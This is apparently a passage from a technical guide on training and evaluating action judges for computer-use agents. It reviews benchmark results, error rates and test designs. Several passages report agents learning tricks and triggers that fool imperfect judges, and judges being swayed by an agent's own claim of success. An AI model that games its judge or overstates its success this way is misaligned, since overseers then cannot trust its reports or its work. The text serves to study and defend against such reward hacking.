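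Corrections for false rejections need fresh labels too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a system in which a small language model reviews answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. These reviews give a running estimate of the false-rejection rate, which the training then corrects for. The developer of an action judge could review rejected actions in the same way to find valid ones, such as calendar taps, that a search for false acceptances would miss.

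Occasional access to a reliable judge also helps, but Egashira and colleagues had to use one often. Gupta and Joshi report that using the perfect checker at every tenth training step let the model recover from a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

Retraining the judge on the tricks an agent has found works better, though not permanently. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, it reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. A new search against the retrained judges still found tricks that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. After each retraining, a developer therefore needs to take a new sample of the current agent's accepted actions and have people check them, along with some rejected ones.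 The developer can then add the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected actions to the older examples in the next training set.

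## Testing the finished judge on mistakes it was not trained on

A test set from the same pipeline as the training set has the same kinds of error, the same labelling mistakes and often the same apps. A judge can score well on it just by learning patterns specific to that pipeline. A better test removes these overlaps one at a time and then checks whether the judge helps an agent.

### A test plan

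Testing starts with keeping some apps out of training. Steps from one recording share almost identical screens, so if the developer assigns steps to training and test at random, the test will contain near-copies of the training examples. Splitting by task is better, but the judge will still have seen the booking page in training. If the developer holds out the whole cinema app, the page will be new to the judge. New tasks in familiar apps make a useful second test set, because comparing results on the two sets shows how much the judge depends on having seen an app before. The number of different tasks matters as well as the number of runs. The test set of Song and colleagues has about 200 agent runs but only 10 tasks, so a single odd task can shift the result noticeably.

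The second step is to hold out one method of producing negatives. Wu and colleagues made their negatives with rules for four kinds of failure, but tested the rules only as a group. A developer could instead train on three of the rules, test on the fourth, and repeat this for each rule. If the judge accepted 10% of taps on wrong elements when it had trained on that rule, and 50% when it hadn't, most of what it learned from the rule would be specific to that rule.

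Third, the judge should be tested on real mistakes that people have labelled, ideally from the agent it will work with and at least one other. A run can fail without the agent having made a mistake. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into agent failures, valid results that the checker rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. Two language models disagreed about the verdict or category of 74 of the 150 runs, and two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74.

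Labels from checking scripts can make a judge look too lenient. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a manual audit found no mistakes among the runs that OSWorld's scripts had passed, but two annotators agreed that 34 of the runs the scripts had failed were valid. In one of these, the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. A judge that accepted those runs would be right, but each would count as a false acceptance if the scripts' labels were used to score it.

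Human annotators also make mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that the annotators of another benchmark had marked as successful, and found that 8 had failed. One of the 8 was a hard negative of the "Confirm seats" kind. The task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

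The developer should report the false-acceptance rate separately for easy, moderate and hard wrong actions, and the false-rejection rate separately for ordinary and unusual right actions. The overall false-acceptance rate depends on the mix of wrong actions in the test. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of easy wrong actions, 10% of moderate ones and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the wrong actions in a test are easy, 15% moderate and 5% hard, its overall false-acceptance rate is 5.6%. If the three grades are equally common, the same judge's rate is 20.7%.

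The last step is to run an agent on the same tasks with and without the judge, several times each. A third set of runs should reject the same share of actions at random, because asking an agent to try again may help even if the judge's verdicts are no better than chance. The judge's threshold for rejecting an action has to stay fixed throughout.

### Results on OS-Critic Bench

OS-Critic Bench, which Wu and colleagues built to test OS-Oracle, covers the third step of this plan. It contains 738 human-labelled actions, with 438 on phones, 152 on desktops and 148 on the web. Half of the actions are correct, and a valid action counts as correct even if it differs from the recorded one.

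The table gives each judge's accuracy and the two rates it combines. The rates are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that F1 treats right actions as the positive class.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected | Phone | Desktop | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67% | 69% | 69.2% | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 86% | 50% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
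| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 76% | 59% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 67% | 67% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 78% | 46% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0% | 64% | 57% | 61.6% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 89% | 30% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 82% | 35% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 48.9% | 10% | 88% | 50.9% | 50.7% | 41.2% |

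GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B differ by one action in overall accuracy, but GPT-5 accepts fewer wrong actions and rejects more right ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 900 of them right. At these rates, OS-Oracle would accept about 50 of the 100 wrong actions and reject about 130 of the right ones, while GPT-5 would accept 31 wrong actions and reject nearly 300 right ones.

OS-Oracle's training also helped more on phones than on desktops or the web. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 70.8% on phones and from 63.2% to 65.8% on desktops, but left it at 62.2% on the web. This may be because most of the training examples came from phones. The desktop and web tests had only about 150 actions each, so their scores are uncertain by roughly 8 points either way.

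The benchmark only partly tests OS-Oracle on new material. Most of its screens are from held-out parts of the collections OS-Oracle was trained on, so the tasks are new but many of the apps may not be. All the actions come from one agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also OS-Oracle's base model. The results are not divided by grade, so they don't show how many of the missed errors were subtle.

*CUARewardBench* tests judges of single steps and of whole runs, using runs by seven agents in ten categories of desktop software. The subgoal method of Shang and colleagues was 81.3% accurate on it. That score is not directly comparable with the 68% on OS-Critic Bench, because CUARewardBench's annotators labelled only key good and bad actions, and because the method can use screens from after the action, which a judge that blocks actions can't do.

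### Measuring the gap between synthetic and real errors

The judge that scored 68% could be as good as MagicGUI-RMS, which scored above 90% on its easy and moderate cases, because the tests differed. The MagicGUI-RMS cases came from that judge's own training pipeline, with labels based on recorded actions, and they involved different apps and a different mix of errors.

To measure the gap, a developer could take 400 screens from held-out apps and collect three actions for each: a right one, a wrong one made by a rule and a wrong one proposed by an agent. People would check all three, and the two wrong actions would be of the same type where possible. Each wrong action would be compared with the same right action, so only the source of the error would differ.

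Agents' errors may simply be harder, so the developer should also test the model from before it was trained as a judge. In this invented example, both versions have thresholds at which they reject 5% of the right actions:

| Judge | Rule-made errors accepted | Agents' errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
| After training on rule-made errors | 8% | 45% |

Before training, the judge's rate of false acceptances was 10 points higher on the agents' errors than on the rule-made errors. Training reduced the rate by 42 points on the rule-made errors but by only 15 on the agents' errors, so roughly a third of the improvement carried over. If the developer tested only on rule-made errors, the judge would seem nearly finished.

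No published test of an action judge has this design, but the results of Song and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their judge of whole runs, ExeVRM-8B, was 5.5 to 8 points more accurate than Seed-2.0 Pro, a general model from ByteDance, on the three sets where the negatives were successful runs with changed instructions. On real agent runs, it was 2.6 points less accurate than Seed-2.0 Pro. This pattern would be expected if some of its skill applied only to the synthetic negatives. However, the real runs cover only those 10 tasks, and the four sets differ in other ways.

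A judge trained on synthetic errors may still miss real ones, even if the two are similar. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the injected arithmetic errors included 95 to 99% of the mistakes that three models naturally made, but training on them did not teach the models to correct themselves. This is only indirect evidence, because correcting one's own work is a different skill from judging someone else's. It is still a good reason to test such a judge on real errors.

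### Tests of whole runs

An agent usually ends a run by declaring the task finished, and a judge can assess that declaration only by considering the whole run. Wang and colleagues' Plan-RewardBench, which asks a judge to pick the better of two runs, shows how much a judge's score depends on the task. The table compares Qwen-Plus, the best judge overall, with GPT-5, and guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of task | Pairs | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 |
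|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from one request, easier | 144 | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Planning from one request, harder | 158 | 74.7% | 62.2% |
| Planning over several requests, easier | 109 | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| Planning over several requests, harder | 73 | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | 63.7% | 69.7% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 55.9% | 84.8% |

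GPT-5 did no better than guessing on the harder planning tasks with several requests, but it was the best judge on unsafe requests. Length was also a problem, as several judges scored below 50% on examples longer than 32,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also report that when the user changes a request partway through, weak judges tend to favour a run that completes the original plan. In the film booking, such judges would reward a smooth purchase of Friday tickets after the user had switched to Saturday. They also tend to reward unnecessary tool calls and repeats of a call that has just failed. The test only has judges pick the better run, so it can't measure rates of false acceptance or false rejection.

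*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. Its dataset has 1,019 runs on Windows, Ubuntu, Android and the web by agents from four model families. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The agent failed in 57% of all runs and in 70% of a harder subset of 284, which consists mostly of runs the annotators had disagreed on.

The table shows the errors of seven of the judges. OS-Shepherd-9B is a judge that Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained from Qwen3.5-9B.

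| Judge | All runs: successes rejected | All runs: failures accepted | Hard runs: successes rejected | Hard runs: failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | 13.2% | 12.1% | 57.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.1% | 12.8% | 52.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 53.7% | 1.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 40.1% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
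| OS-Shepherd-9B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 33.7% | 42.4% |

Most of the 27 judges were too lenient, and together they made three times as many false acceptances as false rejections. Accepting an incomplete task as finished accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on both sets, with 89.7% on all runs and 69.7% on the hard ones, but a judge that rejected every hard run would have matched the second score. Models released since the study may do better.

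Sun, Cheng and colleagues trace the leniency to the agent's own account of what it did. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. Judges therefore rely heavily on the text, but much of that text is useful evidence, so a more direct test would leave the run unchanged and edit only the agent's closing claim of success.

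Combining judges helped little, because they tended to be wrong about the same runs. A majority vote of the best three was about a point more accurate than the best one alone. Rerunning a single judge on the same inputs, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts.

After training, OS-Shepherd-9B accepted 14.0% of failures, down from 40.1%, but rejected 13.4% of successes, up from 1.1%. The average of its accuracy on successes and on failures rose from 79.4% to 86.3%, so it had become better at telling them apart. On three outside benchmarks, this average barely changed. The judge caught more failures there but recognised somewhat fewer successes on some of the tests, so training had mainly made it stricter.

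### Effects on a working agent

A judge that is better at spotting mistakes may still do little to help an agent complete tasks. The table gives success rates on live tasks. The last four rows come from tests by Lee and colleagues, who built the judge HIVIG, and are averages over a web, a phone and a Windows benchmark.

| Agent | Judge | Without judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on OSWorld | OS-Oracle-7B | 29.2% | 31.0% |
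| Qwen2.5-VL, on AndroidWorld | BBCritic-7B | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | GUI-Critic-R1 | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GUI-Critic-R1 | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | HIVIG | 31.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HIVIG | 41.4% | 50.4% |

OS-Oracle's gain amounts to six or seven of OSWorld's roughly 360 tasks, and BBCritic's to about five of AndroidWorld's 116. Differences this small could change if someone repeated the runs. BBCritic looked more useful on recorded tasks, where Sun and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's step success on AndroidControl by 9.8 points. Every step in a recorded test starts from a correct screen, whereas a single mistake in a live test can spoil all the steps that follow.

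GUI-Critic-R1 helped the weaker agent slightly and made the stronger one worse. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that are right, a the judge's false-acceptance rate and b its false-rejection rate. After a rejection, the agent makes one more proposal and carries it out. Let c be the chance that this second proposal is right when the first was wrong, and w the chance that it is wrong when the first was right. The judge then changes the share of right steps by

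(1 − q)(1 − a)c − qbw

The first part is the gain from mistakes the judge repairs, and the second is the loss from right actions it spoils. Suppose c is 0.3, w is 0.1, and the judge has OS-Oracle's error rates from OS-Critic Bench, 0.50 and 0.14. The judge then adds 5.2 points if the agent is right 60% of the time, but subtracts 0.6 points if the agent is right 95% of the time, because there are fewer mistakes to repair and more right actions to spoil.

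The same calculation suggests why GPT-4o tended to make UI-TARS worse when Wu and colleagues used it as the judge. On OS-Critic Bench, GPT-4o caught nearly as many wrong actions as OS-Oracle (46% vs. 50%) but rejected more of the right ones (22% vs. 14%). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, OS-Oracle would add 0.2 points and GPT-4o would subtract 0.6. The values of c and w are invented, but the calculation shows that false rejections alone can turn a small gain into a loss.

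A judge also can't choose a right action that the agent never proposes. Suppose an agent makes eight proposals at each of 100 steps. At 80 steps all eight are right, at 12 none are, and at the other 8 half are. Without a judge, the agent gets about 84 steps right. A judge that picks correctly at three-quarters of the mixed steps raises this to 86, and a perfect judge would add only two more.

More proposals won't necessarily help, because an agent often repeats the same misunderstanding. If it doesn't know that a cinema app needs a tap on "Apply", all eight proposals may be "Confirm seats". Before improving a judge, a developer should have people mark each proposal right or wrong at a sample of steps, and count how often at least one is right. That gives the highest step success any judge could reach by choosing among the proposals.

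Lee and colleagues argue that a score does not help the agent find a better action when every proposal is poor, so HIVIG explains what is wrong with a rejected action. It also keeps a summary of what the agent has achieved. The accuracy of its verdicts may therefore explain only part of its larger gains.

### Finding out what is wrong with a judge

The prompt is the easiest thing to check first, because changing it was enough to turn GPT-5 from a lenient judge into a strict one in tests by Shang and colleagues. The table lists other common causes.

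| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient with all grades of error | Threshold too low | Reset the threshold on labelled actions from the current agent |
| Lenient only with hard errors | Too few hard negatives, or missing facts about the app | Give the judge the app's procedure and see whether it then rejects the errors |
| Lenient when the agent reports success | Reliance on the agent's account | Edit the closing claim and leave the screens unchanged |
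| Too strict with all right actions | Too many wrong actions in training for the threshold in use | Lower the threshold and see whether false acceptances stay acceptable |
| Too strict with unusual right actions | Valid alternatives labelled as wrong, or too few hard positives | Have people review a sample of the hard negatives |
| Catches its own kind of synthetic error but misses agents' errors | Reliance on traces of the editing method | Apply harmless versions of the edits to right actions, and retrain without one method |
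| Accurate in tests, but the agent does no better | No right proposal to choose, or too many false rejections | Count the steps with at least one right proposal, and the right actions that retries spoil |
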